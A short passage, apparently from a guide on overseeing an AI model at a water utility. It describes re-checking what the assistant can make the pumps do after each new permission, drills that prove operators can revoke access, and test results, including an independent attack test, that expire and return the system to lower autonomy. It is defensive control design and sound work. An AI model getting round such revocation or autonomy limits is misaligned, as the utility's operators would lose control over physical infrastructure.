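Whenever the utility grants the assistant a new permission, the engineer checks again what the assistant can cause the pumps to do. The next stand-down drill must show that the operator can revoke the permission, and how quickly. The utility can decline the permission if a small convenience doesn't justify another drill.

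Some changes happen without an announcement, such as when valves age, staff leave, or a provider changes a hosted model without renaming it. The utility should therefore also have each test result expire after a set period, such as a year for the independent attack and three months for the valve timing. When a result expires, the system returns to its previous level of autonomy until someone repeats the test.
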